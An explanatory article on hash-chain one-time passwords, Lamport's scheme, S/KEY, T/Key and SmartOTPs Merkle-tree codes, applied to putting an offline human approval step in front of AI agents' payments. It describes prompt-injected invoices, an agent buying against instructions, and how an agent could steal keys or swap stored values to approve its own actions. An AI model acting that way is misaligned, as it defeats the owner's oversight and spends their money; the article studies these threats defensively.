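# Hash-chain one-time passwords and Merkle trees for approving AI agents' actions from an offline device

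## What would it mean to put an AI agent's actions behind an offline device?

An AI agent is a language model that takes actions through tools, such as making payments, sending messages or deploying software. Some of these actions can do serious harm if the agent gets them wrong. One safeguard is to require a person to approve each of them with a code from a device that has no data connection to anything, including the agent's computer.

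Suppose an agent at a small engineering firm reads a steel supplier's invoice and prepares a payment of £40,000, filling in the amount and the account number. The owner checks both on the screen of a signing device and presses its button. The program that controls the firm's money records the request as number 17 and waits. The owner then takes a second device out of a drawer, keys in 17, and copies the twelve words on its display into the computer. The program checks the words and pays. The agent can't make the payment without those words, and it can't get them from the second device because that device isn't connected to any cable or network.

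The twelve words are a one-time code, a secret value that authorises one action and cannot be used again. In *SmartOTPs*, Homoliak, Breitenbacher and colleagues (2018) built an arrangement of this kind for cryptocurrency wallets. Their design does not include an AI agent, and whether it would work with one is an open question.

### Why put a person in the way

AI agents now spend real money. OpenAI launched a wallet for its agents in November 2026, and according to its *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), every purchase requires a security check. The user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves the purchase with a face or fingerprint scan (Constantin, *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, 2026).

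Other agents reach money without such a product. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that major US banks have found third-party agents inside customers' accounts, generally because the customers had shared their logins. Some of the agents appeared to act independently of the user's request. The sources are unnamed, and a Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had seen no rogue agents on its platforms, so it is hard to know how common this is. Agents are also used outside finance. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, describes them as increasingly integrated into mission-critical environments, where a mistake could take down a service.

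An agent can make a mistake on its own. Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, imagines a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent finds one and orders it anyway. A third party can also mislead an agent through the text it reads, which is called prompt injection. In *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a commentary from the British security think tank RUSI, a tiny business lets an agent pay routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster emails an invoice with hidden text that gives new bank details, and the agent pays the fraudster.

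Both stories are invented, and neither is evidence of how often such things happen, but the second involves a real weakness, prompt injection. The trade publication CyberScoop notes that some companies admit it may never be solved. If they are right, other instructions could always override a safeguard that consists of instructions to the model, so the check on a large payment has to be somewhere that text cannot change it.

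Government agencies have reached a similar view. In the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six agencies from five countries tell organisations to anticipate what could go wrong. According to CyberScoop, the guidance calls for a human to approve high-impact actions and for the system's designers, not the agent, to decide which actions those are. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, one of the six, urged oversight and tight access controls again in August.

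However, sign-off can mean very little if it happens on the computer that the agent operates, because the agent can access both an approval button and any password the person types there. One bank executive told Mills that the bank already struggles to tell whether a user has authorised an agent or the agent has gained access by itself, even when the login is correct. A code from an unconnected device is better evidence of authorisation, since somebody must have had the device in hand to read it.

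### The parts it is made of

A blockchain is a public ledger that many computers maintain together and whose entries are hard to change later. Some blockchains also run programs called smart contracts, which can hold funds and release them only under rules written into the code. In SmartOTPs, a smart contract called the wallet contract guards the money, and anyone can read what it stores.

That openness rules out the usual login codes. The six-digit codes in a phone app depend on a secret key that the phone shares with the server. As Homoliak and colleagues point out, a wallet contract would have to keep its copy of the key in public, so anyone could produce the codes. The contract needs a way to check codes without being able to make them.

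A one-way hash function provides this. It turns any input into a fixed-length string. The same input always gives the same output, a slightly different input gives an entirely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to recover an unknown input from its output except by guessing. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns "hello" into a string that begins 2cf24dba and "Hello" into one that begins 185f8db3. If h(x) is the hash of x, a verifier can store h(x) and check x when it arrives by hashing it, and a thief who copies h(x) would still have to guess x.

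A hash chain produces several codes from one secret. The owner starts with a secret value a and hashes three times: b = h(a), c = h(b), d = h(c). The verifier stores d, which can be public. The first code is c; the verifier hashes it, gets d, and accepts. The second code is b, which hashes to c, and the third is a, which hashes to b. The owner reveals the values in the reverse of the order in which they were generated. Someone who has seen c can compute d, which can already be public, but cannot compute b, the next code.

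A Merkle tree is a tree of hashes whose single top value, the root, commits to all the values at the bottom, the leaves. Here is one for four codes, numbered from 0, where ‖ means that one string follows directly on another:

```
                 root = h(M ‖ N)
                /               \
      M = h(L0 ‖ L1)        N = h(L2 ‖ L3)
        /       \             /       \
      L0         L1         L2         L3
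   h(code 0)  h(code 1)  h(code 2)  h(code 3)
```

The verifier stores only the root. To prove that code 2 belongs to the tree, the person supplies the code, and ordinary software supplies L3 and M. The verifier hashes the code to get L2, hashes L2 with L3 to get N, and hashes M with N. If the result equals the root, the code is genuine. The verifier uses the code's number to decide on which side to put each value, so code 1 would fail if submitted as code 2, even though it belongs to the same tree.

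L3 and M are the membership proof. A proof takes two hashes in a tree of four codes, and each doubling of the tree adds one more, so a tree of about a million codes takes twenty. None of these hashes reveals a code, so an ordinary computer can store them all.

A digital signature, unlike a one-time code, is tied to a specific message. The signer keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key. Anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed this exact message, and the check fails if a single digit of the amount has changed. Nothing in the twelve words of the one-time code refers to £40,000 or to steel. Homoliak and colleagues therefore use both, in two stages. The person signs the request, the contract stores it under an operation number, and only the code for that number releases it. The signing key is the first factor and the code is the second, so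 a thief who has stolen only the key cannot make the payment.

An air gap is the absence of any data connection, so a person has to carry data across by typing it or scanning a QR code. People will not type much, so codes have to be short. SmartOTPs uses 16-byte codes, each about twelve words long. Six digits would be easier to type, but the hashes are public, so anyone could hash all million possible codes and find the one that matches. Sixteen bytes allow about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities, which is far too many to try.

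### Who takes part

Six parties had a hand in the steel payment.

| Party | What it is | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Person | The owner of the money, or whoever answers for the system | Read the request, approved it and carried the code across |
| Agent | A language model with tools | Prepared the payment |
| Client | Ordinary computer or phone software that prepares requests and stores the tree's public hashes | Passed the request on, and added the membership proof to the code |
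| Signing wallet | A separate hardware device that holds the person's signing key and displays what it signs | Showed the payee and amount, and signed at the press of a button |
| Authenticator | The offline device that holds the seed, the secret from which it computes every one-time code | Displayed the code for number 17 |
| Verifier | The program that controls the money or system; in SmartOTPs, the wallet contract | Checked the signature, assigned the number, checked the code and paid |

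In SmartOTPs, the person enters the details of each operation into the client. Here the agent enters them, so it sits next to the client or inside it, and it is safest to assume that the agent can read or alter whatever the client can. Homoliak and colleagues allow for an attacker who tampers with the client, which is the closest thing in their design to a misbehaving agent.

The verifier's position matters just as much. A wallet contract holds the funds itself, so they can only be withdrawn through it. A company's bank account or server usually has several ways in, and requiring a code on one of them doesn't stop an agent that has a working login for another.

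### An allowance or an approval

A person can consent to many actions at once by giving the agent a standing allowance, which lets it act alone within limits such as a daily maximum or a fixed list of suppliers. Otherwise, the person must approve each action.

Everyday shopping is probably moving towards allowances. Constantin reports that OpenAI expects users eventually to hand purchases over to their agents entirely, with limits on spending, categories or time periods. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, thinks they should, because an agent that needs approval for every purchase is "a faster checkout button, not an agent." RUSI explains that the UK's payment regulations allow a payer to consent in advance instead of approving each transaction.

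An allowance of £500 a day limits losses to £500 a day, but it doesn't prevent bad purchases within that limit. In Wagman's own example, an agent with a $5,000 holiday budget books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach, then lets the airline's agent remove the checked bags. The user had authorised every payment. Requiring approval for each booking would at least have shown someone the dates before the money was spent, though this only helps if the person reads them.

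Allowances can also become outdated. Luitel points out that permission granted weeks ago may still let an agent make a purchase today, when its instruction is only to browse. A limit on amounts can also fail to prevent fraud. In RUSI's invoice story, the fraud is well under £1,000, but a rule that the agent may pay only existing suppliers at verified bank details would have stopped it.

The two forms of consent can be combined, with an allowance for small and routine spending and a code for anything large or hard to undo. Luitel similarly proposes that a bank transfer or a release of medical records could trigger fresh confirmation. In SmartOTPs, a wallet contract can enforce daily spending limits, and changing the limit requires both a signature and a code. Without that rule, an agent could spend its allowance and then raise the limit.

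### Three tests

Whether one-time codes could stop an agent from acting without approval depends on where the secrets are kept, what each code approves, and how long the codes last.

The secrets must first be kept from the agent, because everything else depends on this. An agent that gets the seed can compute every code the authenticator will ever display, which makes the device useless. The seed and the unused codes must therefore stay out of the agent's reach, and off any machine it can use, from the day the owner sets up the device until they replace it. The signing key needs the same scrutiny, because an agent that could sign for itself could pass one of the two factors without the person's knowledge.

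To pass the test of one code for one known action, code 17 must release request 17 once and never release any other request, and the person must know what request 17 is. Hashes can enforce the first requirement. The second depends on a trustworthy screen and on somebody who reads it. RUSI's invoice would be a hard case because it would show a familiar supplier's name above an unfamiliar account number. If the owner approved it, the money would be lost even though every code was valid.

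The supply of codes is also limited, because each code works once and a tree holds a fixed number of them. A person may make three large payments in a week, while an agent can produce hundreds of requests in a day. At twenty approvals a day, a tree of about a million codes would last some 140 years if only approvals used them up, and the owner would tire of typing twelve words each time long before then. In SmartOTPs, however, every signed request takes up a number and its code, even if the person never confirms it.

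## How does a single chain of one-time passwords work, and why is it not enough?

The hash chain began as a way to log in to a distant computer over a line that somebody else might be listening to. Lamport (1981), in *Password Authentication with Insecure Communication*, listed three ways for an intruder to learn a password: read the computer's password file, listen while the user sends the password, or guess an easy word chosen by a careless user. Lamport's scheme deals with the first two. No login procedure can prevent the third, because a computer cannot tell two people apart when they send the same password.

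Storing the hash h(x) instead of the password x, already a common practice at the time, protects the password file, but an eavesdropper can still record x during a login and send it again. The password therefore has to change at every login, and Lamport considered two simple ways to do this. The user and the computer could each store a thousand values, which was a lot to keep. Or the user could send the hash of the next password during each login, but then a line fault or an intruder's interference could leave the computer without the value it needed next time.

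### Lamport's chain

Lamport's answer was the hash chain. Write hⁿ(x) for the result of hashing x n times. With a thousand passwords, the scheme works like this:

1. The user picks a random secret x, and the terminal hashes it 1,000 times. The user delivers h¹⁰⁰⁰(x) to the computer by a route that nobody can tamper with. Lamport suggested copying it from the screen and carrying it to the computer centre.
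2. At the first login, the user sends h⁹⁹⁹(x). The computer hashes it once and compares the result with the value it has stored.
3. If the two match, the computer lets the user in and stores h⁹⁹⁹(x) in place of the old value.
4. At the second login, the user sends h⁹⁹⁸(x), which the computer checks against h⁹⁹⁹(x), and so on. The thousandth password is x itself, and after that the user has to choose a new secret.

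In a chain of n passwords, the i-th is hⁿ⁻ⁱ(x). The user's side needs to store only x, and the computer stores a single value. The computer's starting value must be genuine, because anyone who replaced it with the end of their own chain could log in as the user.

Recording many passwords gives a listener no advantage over recording only the latest one. After 987 logins, that password is h¹³(x), and the listener can compute the other 986 by hashing it repeatedly.

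The chain also works if the computer loses track of which password is next. If a crash sends the computer back to an old record, it may ask for a password that the user has already sent and a listener has recorded. Lamport's remedy was to skip ahead. If the restored record lists password 374 as next, and the user could have logged in at most twice since the record was made, the computer asks for password 376 and checks it by hashing it three times. Skipping works because anyone who has a later password can compute all the earlier ones, but the same property causes trouble when the codes approve payments.

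### What a thief finds on the server

In Lamport's scheme, someone who steals the computer's records gets the last password each user sent. The computer will not accept those passwords again, and the thief cannot work out the next ones from them.

The six-digit login codes common today don't have this advantage, because the server holds the same key as the user's device. In *HOTP* (M'Raihi, Bellare and colleagues, 2005), each side feeds the key and a running counter into HMAC, a hash function that takes a secret key, and shortens the result to six digits or more. The server then compares the two codes. *TOTP* (M'Raihi, Machani and colleagues, 2011) replaces the counter with the time, measured in 30-second steps, which is why the codes in a phone app keep changing.

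These codes are popular because they never run out and six digits are easy to type. A code this short is safe only because the server can limit guesses. The HOTP specification gives an attacker's chance of success against a six-digit code as s × v / 10⁶, where s is the number of upcoming codes the server will accept and v is the number of guesses it allows. The server accepts more than one code in case the two counters have drifted apart. With ten acceptable codes and five guesses, the chance is one in 20,000.

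The weak point is the server's copy of the keys. Both specifications recommend encrypting the keys in tamper-resistant hardware and decrypting each one only while checking a password. Some servers derive every user's key from one master key, and M'Raihi and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who stole the master key could rebuild them all. *T/Key* (Kogan, Manohar and Boneh, 2017) cites a real case, the 2011 break-in at RSA, whose SecurID devices many companies used for logins. Attacks on some of those companies followed.

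If an AI agent could read the files on the server that checks approvals, it would learn the HOTP or TOTP keys and could compute every future code. If the server used a hash chain instead, the agent would learn nothing useful from the stored value. Permission to change the files would be far more dangerous, because the agent could replace the user's stored value with one from its own chain and then approve its own actions.

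### S/KEY

In a later note on the paper, Lamport called the scheme "a cute hack" and named two systems that built on it, including S/KEY, which the US telephone research company Bellcore released for public use. *The S/KEY One-Time Password System* (Haller, 1995) documented S/KEY, and *A One-Time Password System* (Haller, Metz and colleagues, 1998) turned it into an internet standard.

An S/KEY user starts from a secret phrase. The server sends a short public string, and the software joins the two and hashes them to get the start of the chain. Haller calls the public string a "seed", but unlike an authenticator's seed, it isn't secret. The seed lets someone use the same phrase on several machines without producing the same codes.

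Each code is 64 bits long, which Haller judged long enough to be secure and short enough to type. The software turns it into six English words of up to four letters, from a fixed dictionary of 2,048. Each word carries 11 bits, so six carry 66, and the 1998 standard uses the two spare bits to catch typing mistakes. An example code in that standard is OUST COAT FOAL MUG BEAK TOTE. One of the S/KEY programs could also display several codes in advance, so a user could write them on paper, a very simple offline device, and log in from a machine without the software.

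At each login the server sends a number, which goes down by one every time, and the user's software hashes the starting value that many times. Checking works as in Lamport's scheme. Before the number runs out, the user has to start a new chain, usually by changing the public string and resetting the number to between 500 and 1,000. Under the 1998 standard, the user should also supply a code from the old chain to do this, so that a passer-by at an unattended terminal can't start a new chain in the user's name. A user who logs in with the last code has none left for this step.

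S/KEY protects against eavesdroppers who replay the codes they capture, but Haller states that it does not protect against an attacker who can intercept and alter messages in transit. Kogan and colleagues add two further weaknesses. An unused code stays valid indefinitely, so a thief can steal one and use it much later. And because the server tells the user which numbered code to send, someone impersonating the server can request a code from further along the chain, then hash it to get all the codes in between. Even for logins, then, it is safe for later codes to reveal earlier ones only if the user gives them out in order.

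### T/Key

Kogan and colleagues designed T/Key so that codes expire, as in TOTP, but the server stores no secrets, as with a hash chain. The phone generates a chain of about two million values and gives the last one to the server. The phone then moves back one value along the chain every 30 seconds, whether or not anyone is logging in, and displays the current value as a QR code or as 11 or 12 words.

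The server stores the last code it accepted and the time of that login. If the next login comes a week later, 20,160 30-second intervals have passed, so the server hashes the new code 20,160 times and compares the result with the stored code.

A chain this long creates a security problem that S/KEY's short chains largely avoided. Someone who steals the stored value today knows which position in the chain will be valid a year from now, and has a year to search for the code at that position. The search is easier if every step uses the same hash function, because an attacker who hits any of the two million values can follow the chain forwards to its public end and will pass the needed input on the way. For such a chain of k steps, the attack is about k times as likely to succeed as an attack on a single hash.

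T/Key therefore uses a different function at each step. It hashes the value together with the number of the time slot and a random string belonging to that user, so a guess helps only if it hits the right value at the right step. Kogan and colleagues proved that an attacker's chance of success is then at most

(2T + 2k + 1) / 2ⁿ

where T is the number of hashes the attacker can compute, k is the length of the chain and n is the length of a code in bits. The proof treats the hash functions as perfectly random. If T is larger than k, the top of the fraction is less than 4T, so with 130-bit codes the chance is below T / 2¹²⁸. That is the usual modern standard, known as 128-bit security, and it costs only two extra bits. The length of the chain hardly matters any more.

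Its length does affect speed. Kogan and colleagues timed T/Key on a Samsung Galaxy S7 phone and an ordinary computer acting as the server:

| Life of the chain | Setup on the phone | Producing a code, average | Producing a code, slowest | Checking a code after the longest possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 7.5 s | 0.3 s | 0.6 s | 0.4 s |
| 2 years | 14 s | 0.5 s | 0.9 s | 0.8 s |
| 4 years | 28 s | 0.8 s | 1.6 s | 1.6 s |

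The phone does this by storing 20 values from along the chain and hashing forwards from the nearest one. These times are fine for a login, but Yin, He and colleagues (2020), in *An Efficient Two-Factor Authentication Scheme Based on the Merkle Tree*, considered them too slow because the work grows with the length of the chain. They replaced the single long chain with 1,024 short ones under a Merkle tree, each supplying 1,024 codes. That gives about a million codes, enough for one every 30 seconds for about a year, and the server never has to hash along more than one short chain.

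A chain that follows the clock uses up codes whether or not the owner needs them. At 30 seconds each, two million codes last 60 million seconds, or about 1.9 years. An owner who approves three payments a week would use around 300 of them in that time, and the rest would expire unused. Kogan and colleagues don't consider having to renew the chain a serious drawback, since security guidance recommends replacing such keys every year or two anyway.

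T/Key has a more basic limitation for approving an agent's actions. A code shows that somebody had the phone in hand during a particular half-minute, but it isn't tied to any particular request. Kogan and colleagues also assume that the user's laptop has no malicious software, because such software could take over the session after login. That assumption is hard to justify when an agent works on the laptop and may have followed instructions hidden in an invoice.

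### When several requests are waiting

Homoliak and colleagues considered a single chain for their wallet contract. They set three requirements for the codes, and a single chain fails the last:

- **Authenticity:** each code must come from one particular authenticator.
- **Linkage:** each code must confirm exactly one request.
- **Independence:** nobody may be able to work out the code for one request from the codes for others.

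Suppose the steel firm's codes came from a single chain of 1,000, with one code for each operation number. Code 17 would be h⁹⁸³(x) and code 19 would be h⁹⁸¹(x), so anyone who saw code 19 could hash it twice and get code 17. This does no harm at a login, because the server no longer accepts the seventeenth password by the time the user sends the nineteenth.

An approval is different because a request can stay unconfirmed while later ones are confirmed. The owner might sign request 17, notice afterwards that the account number is wrong, and decide never to confirm it. If the owner then confirms request 19, anyone who sees code 19 can compute code 17 and approve the rejected payment. Homoliak and colleagues consider a worse case, in which a thief has stolen the signing key and submitted a request the owner has never seen. The owner's next genuine confirmation would reveal the code needed to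 approve it.

Lamport's server discards old passwords as soon as it accepts a new one, but a similar rule would come too late on a public blockchain, where other people can see a transaction before the contract processes it and can pay a higher fee to have their own processed first. The earlier request could therefore go through before the contract cancelled it.

A stricter rule would let the owner confirm only the newest request, so that a leaked code couldn't be used to confirm an older one. Homoliak and colleagues rejected this rule because a thief with the signing key could submit a new request each time the owner tried to confirm one. The owner's request would then no longer be the newest, and the contract would reject the confirmation. The thief could keep the owner from moving the money this way, even without being able to steal it.

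The rule would be awkward even without a thief, because an owner who signed five invoices in a row could confirm only the fifth. Login systems can tolerate a similar restriction because a login takes only seconds. The 1998 standard suggests that a server allow each user one login attempt at a time, with a time limit so that nobody can block the account by leaving an attempt unfinished. A payment, however, may wait for hours until somebody has time to look at it.

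An AI agent would make waiting requests more common, because it can prepare a dozen while the owner is away. The owner has to be able to approve some and refuse others, in any order, without one answer affecting another. SmartOTPs still uses hash chains, but it takes consecutive codes from different chains. It works through the chains in layers and cancels each layer before opening the next.

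## How does SmartOTPs join many chains under one Merkle tree?

Homoliak and colleagues first designed a version of SmartOTPs without chains, in which every code has its own leaf in the Merkle tree. They then put a chain under each leaf to get more codes from a tree of the same size, and made two further changes to limit the cost of checking codes on a blockchain.

### A leaf for every code

The authenticator's only secret is the seed, which is 128 bits long in the prototype. To get the code for operation number i, the authenticator hashes the seed together with the number:

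code i = h(seed ‖ i)

This is a pseudorandom function, so its outputs look random to anyone who doesn't know the seed. Seeing codes 16 and 18 doesn't help someone find code 17. The authenticator can produce codes in any order without storing a list of them. When the owner of the steel firm enters 17, the authenticator hashes the seed with 17 and displays the result as twelve words.

The hashes of these codes are the leaves of the Merkle tree, and the wallet contract stores the tree's root from the start. Homoliak and colleagues compare the root to a public key, because the contract can use it to check codes but not to make them.

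The basic version meets all three requirements, including independence, which a single chain does not meet. The codes are authentic because only codes from this seed lead to this root. Each code has a fixed place in the tree, which the contract computes from the operation number, so code 17 cannot confirm request 18. Each code comes directly from the seed, so no code reveals another. *Detecting and Preventing Credential Misuse in OTP-Based Two and Half Factor Authentication* (2022), a later design for logging in to centralised services, builds on this version and leaves out the chains.

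### Only the code crosses the air gap

The contract needs a membership proof as well as a code. In a tree with 1,024 leaves, the proof consists of ten hashes. If the code and the hashes are each 256 bits (32 bytes) long, the eleven values take up 352 bytes. An authenticator that supplied both the code and the proof would give the owner far too much to copy:

| What the owner carries across | Bytes | Words | Smallest-size QR codes |
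|---|---|---|---|
| Code and proof, 256-bit values | 352 | 264 | 21 |
| Code and proof, 128-bit values | 176 | 132 | 11 |
| Code alone, 128 bits | 16 | 12 | 1 |

Homoliak and colleagues cite a typing study in which people took 42 seconds on average to copy 36 English words. At that speed, 264 words would take about five minutes and twelve words would take 14 seconds.

SmartOTPs has the client supply the proof, since the hashes in the tree don't reveal any codes. The client stores all the leaves, computes the proof for the code the owner types in, and sends both to the contract. It can also store the hashes between the leaves and the root, which doubles the storage, so it doesn't have to recompute them for each proof.

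An agent with access to the client could read all these hashes without learning a code. If it altered them, the proofs would no longer lead to the root and the contract would reject the owner's genuine codes, so the agent could block payments but not approve them.

The twelve words come from *BIP 39*, a Bitcoin standard for writing long random numbers as words. As in S/KEY, each word stands for 11 bits, so the 128 bits of the code and four checking bits make twelve words. The checking bits catch about 15 in 16 random copying mistakes, and the contract would reject the rest because the code would be wrong.

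Homoliak and colleagues also looked at digital signatures built only from hashes, which would tie each approval to the details of the payment. Lamport and Diffie's version, the simplest, produces signatures of about 4,000 bytes with 16-byte hashes. Other versions produce shorter signatures but need much more computing. A 16-byte code is easy to carry across an air gap partly because it contains nothing about the payment.

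### Adding the chains

With one leaf per code, the client's storage grows in proportion to the number of codes. Homoliak and colleagues estimate it at 33.6 MB for about a million codes (2²⁰), which is the size of the whole tree, with the leaves taking up half. For about 4.3 billion codes (2³²), they estimate 137.4 GB, which might be too much even for a PC, especially one that handles several wallets.

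Every signed request takes up a number, so a thief with the signing key could sign requests just to use up the codes. Homoliak and colleagues wanted enough codes to make that impractical, even though no owner will approve billions of payments.

SmartOTPs reduces the client's storage by doing more hashing. Each value that the authenticator computes directly from the seed starts a hash chain of P codes, and the chain's leaf in the Merkle tree is the hash of its last code. The client stores one leaf per chain, so each leaf covers P codes instead of one. With 2²⁰ chains of 4,096 codes each, the client can handle 4.3 billion codes with 33.6 MB of storage.

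As in T/Key, each step along a chain uses a different hash function, which SmartOTPs creates by adding the step number to the input. Here, h³(s) is shorthand for three of these steps starting from s.

The table below shows a small example with four chains of four codes each. The chains' starting values are s0 = h(seed ‖ 0), s1 = h(seed ‖ 1), and so on.

| | Chain 0 | Chain 1 | Chain 2 | Chain 3 |
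|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf (public) | h⁴(s0) | h⁴(s1) | h⁴(s2) | h⁴(s3) |
| Layer 1 | code 0 = h³(s0) | code 1 = h³(s1) | code 2 = h³(s2) | code 3 = h³(s3) |
| Layer 2 | code 4 = h²(s0) | code 5 = h²(s1) | code 6 = h²(s2) | code 7 = h²(s3) |
| Layer 3 | code 8 = h(s0) | code 9 = h(s1) | code 10 = h(s2) | code 11 = h(s3) |
| Layer 4 | code 12 = s0 | code 13 = s1 | code 14 = s2 | code 15 = s3 |

The owner uses the codes row by row, from left to right. The codes in a row come from different chains, so none of them reveals another. Hashing a code gives the value above it in its column, so each code reveals all the earlier ones in its chain.

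### Finding the code for a request

The authenticator has to turn an operation number into a place in this table, and Homoliak and colleagues give two formulas for this. The first gives the position in the chain, which is the number of times to hash the starting value. The second gives the index of the chain, which determines the starting value to use.

α(i) = P − ⌊(i mod Nₛ) × P / Nₛ⌋ − 1

β(i) = ⌊i / Nₛ⌋ × (Nₛ / P) + (i mod (Nₛ / P))

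Here i is the operation number, P is the number of codes in a chain, and Nₛ is the number of codes in a subtree, the section of the tree currently in use, so Nₛ / P is the number of chains in a subtree. ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down to a whole number, and "a mod b" is the remainder when a is divided by b.

The small set has just one subtree, with P = 4, Nₛ = 16 and Nₛ / P = 4:

- **Operation 0:** α = 4 − 0 − 1 = 3 and β = 0, so the authenticator hashes the first starting value three times.
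- **Operation 4:** 4 × 4 / 16 = 1, so α = 4 − 1 − 1 = 2. The remainder of 4 divided by 4 is 0, so β = 0. The authenticator hashes the same starting value twice.
- **Operation 15:** 15 × 4 / 16 = 3.75, which rounds down to 3, so α = 0. The remainder of 15 divided by 4 is 3, so β = 3. The code is the fourth starting value itself, with no further hashing.

The contract checks a code by hashing it in the other direction, towards the root. Suppose the owner confirms request 5 with code 5, which is h²(s1). The contract calculates from the number 5 that the code should be in the second layer of chain 1. It hashes the code once to reach the first layer and again to reach the leaf, h⁴(s1). It then combines the leaf with the two hashes in the proof and compares the result with the root.

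The proof also includes the side, left or right, on which each of its hashes goes. The contract rejects the proof if those sides don't lead to chain 1, so the client can't use code 5 as the code for request 6, which belongs to chain 2.

The chains also make the proofs shorter. Sixteen codes with a leaf each would need a proof of four hashes, whereas four chains of four need only two. But the contract then has to hash along the chain. The authenticator does most of the hashing for the first codes, which are near the leaves, and the contract does most of it for later ones. Over the life of the tree, the contract does an average of about P/2 extra hashes per code for chains of length P, or about 2,000 for chains of 4,096. Homoliak and colleagues consider this acceptable because smart-contract platforms charge little for hashing.

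### Cancelling the earlier layers

Hashing code 4 once gives code 0. If the contract still accepted code 0 when the owner revealed code 4, anyone who saw code 4 could confirm request 0, just as with a single chain. The contract therefore uses what Homoliak and colleagues call a sliding window to invalidate the codes of all previous layers, so code 0 is already invalid when the owner uses code 4.

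With a larger set of chains, much more time passes before one code reveals another. With 1,024 chains, codes 17 and 19 are in different chains, so the owner can leave the faulty request 17 unconfirmed and safely confirm request 19. The first code that would reveal code 17 is code 1,041. At twenty signed requests a day, the firm would reach that code about seven weeks later, after the contract had cancelled request 17.

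A single chain can be thought of as a set with only one code in each layer. Cancelling the earlier layers would then let the owner confirm only the newest request, the rule Homoliak and colleagues rejected. With 1,024 chains, the owner can have up to 1,024 requests open in a layer and answer them in any order.

However, some requests stay open longer than others. In the small set, request 0 stays open while the owner signs three more. Request 3 is the last in its layer, so the next request the owner signs will cancel it. To still make that payment, the owner would have to sign it again under a new number. An agent can't cancel a request just by preparing more of them, because the contract numbers a request only after checking the owner's signature.

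The contract has to cancel the old layer before anyone can see a code from the new one. Cancelling request 0 only when the contract accepts code 4 would be too late, for the same reason as with a single chain. Homoliak and colleagues say the contract invalidates earlier layers, but their step-by-step description of how it handles a confirmation does not include this check. Anyone using the design would need to find the check in the contract's program and make sure it happens early enough.

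Kalash, Ghosh and Addya (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Smart Contract Wallets*, also use hash chains to generate codes for a wallet contract. They add a pre-commitment step to protect users from front-running, in which someone gets their own transaction processed before a pending one.

### Storing part of the tree in the contract

In a tree with 1,024 leaves, the contract must process ten hashes from the proof each time it checks a code, and the user pays for that work. Homoliak and colleagues reduce the cost by having the contract store a whole level of the tree, which they call a cached layer. If the contract stores the 128 hashes seven levels below the root, a proof only has to reach that level, which takes three hashes instead of ten.

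Each of the 128 hashes covers eight leaves. The leaf for code 17 is in the third group, which contains leaves 16 to 23, so the contract compares its result only with the third stored hash. The code, the three hashes and the operation number total 68 bytes, slightly more than an ordinary 64-byte digital signature.

The owner pays to store the 128 hashes at the beginning and recovers the money gradually through cheaper confirmations. In tests without chains, storing the level three steps above the leaves was cheapest. For 1,024 codes, storing that level reduced the average cost of a transfer by about 9% if the owner eventually used all the codes.

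### Opening the tree one section at a time

This approach becomes impractical for a very large tree. With 2²⁰ leaves, the level three steps above them contains 131,072 hashes. Homoliak and colleagues used the Ethereum blockchain, which limits the work a single transaction can do, so they could store only 128 hashes when they set up the contract. Even without a limit, the owner would pay in advance for codes they might never use.

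SmartOTPs divides the tree into subtrees. In one example, a tree with 2²⁰ leaves consists of 1,024 subtrees with 1,024 leaves each. With 32 codes in each chain, a subtree supplies 32,768 codes and the whole tree supplies about 33.5 million. The contract stores the root of the whole tree and 128 hashes from the current subtree. The owner pays to store the next subtree's hashes only when they reach that subtree.

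The last code in a subtree is reserved for opening the next one:

1. When the contract reaches the last operation number in the subtree, it stops accepting ordinary requests.
2. The owner keys that number into the authenticator and copies the code into the client as usual.
3. The client sends the contract the code and its proof, along with the next subtree's 128 hashes and a proof that they belong to the tree.
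4. The contract checks the code against the root of the whole tree. It then hashes the 128 values together to get the root of the new subtree, and checks that this root also belongs to the tree.
5. The contract replaces the old hashes with the new ones and cancels any requests that were still waiting in the old subtree.

A thief who intercepted this code could use it only to open the genuine next subtree, because any other hashes would fail the check against the root. The owner doesn't need the signing wallet for this step. Replacing the whole tree after its last subtree requires a longer procedure, because the contract stores nothing to check a new root against.

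The formulas for α and β already allow for subtrees. Suppose the small set had a second subtree with four more chains. For operation 21, the remainder of 21 divided by 16 is 5, and 5 × 4 / 16 rounds down to 1, so α = 4 − 1 − 1 = 2. The chain index is β = 1 × 4 + 1 = 5, so the authenticator hashes the sixth starting value, s5, twice. Code 21 is in the same place in the second subtree as code 5 is in the first.

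### How long a code has to be

Subtrees also make the codes harder to guess. An attacker who hashes a guess can compare the result with every leaf they know, so with 1,024 leaves each guess has 1,024 chances of being right. Using a different hash function at each step of a chain doesn't prevent this, because all the chains use the same function at the same step. Hülsing, Rijneveld and Song describe a related problem in *Mitigating Multi-Target Attacks in Hash-based Signatures*, where earlier signature schemes became less secure as parameters such as tree height increased.

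To work out how much longer the codes need to be, Homoliak and colleagues start from the limit that Kogan and colleagues proved for an attacker's chance of breaking a single chain. For several chains, the chance of breaking at least one is no greater than this limit multiplied by the number of chains. Each doubling of the number of chains can therefore double the attacker's chance, and one extra bit in the code halves it again. This gives the rule for the length of a code:

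S = λ + 2 + log₂(leaves per subtree)

S is the length of a code and λ is the desired security level, both in bits. The 2 is an allowance that T/Key also needs, and log₂ of a number is how many times 1 must be doubled to reach it.

For 128-bit security with 64 leaves per subtree, S = 128 + 2 + 6 = 136 bits. This can be shown as 13 words or as 17 bytes in the smallest QR code, which it fills exactly. With 1,024 leaves, S is 140 bits, which still fits into 13 words but needs the next size of QR code. BIP 39 lists lengths of 12 and 15 words but nothing in between, so a device that displayed 13 would need a slightly different encoding.

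Homoliak and colleagues chose 128-bit codes for their prototype because a code of that length fits in twelve words or the smallest QR code. With 1,024 leaves per subtree, the rule gives a security level of 128 − 2 − 10 = 116 bits. This is below the usual standard, but the difference would matter little in practice. A computer making a billion billion guesses per second would need more than two billion years to try all of the about 8 × 10³⁴ possibilities at 116 bits.

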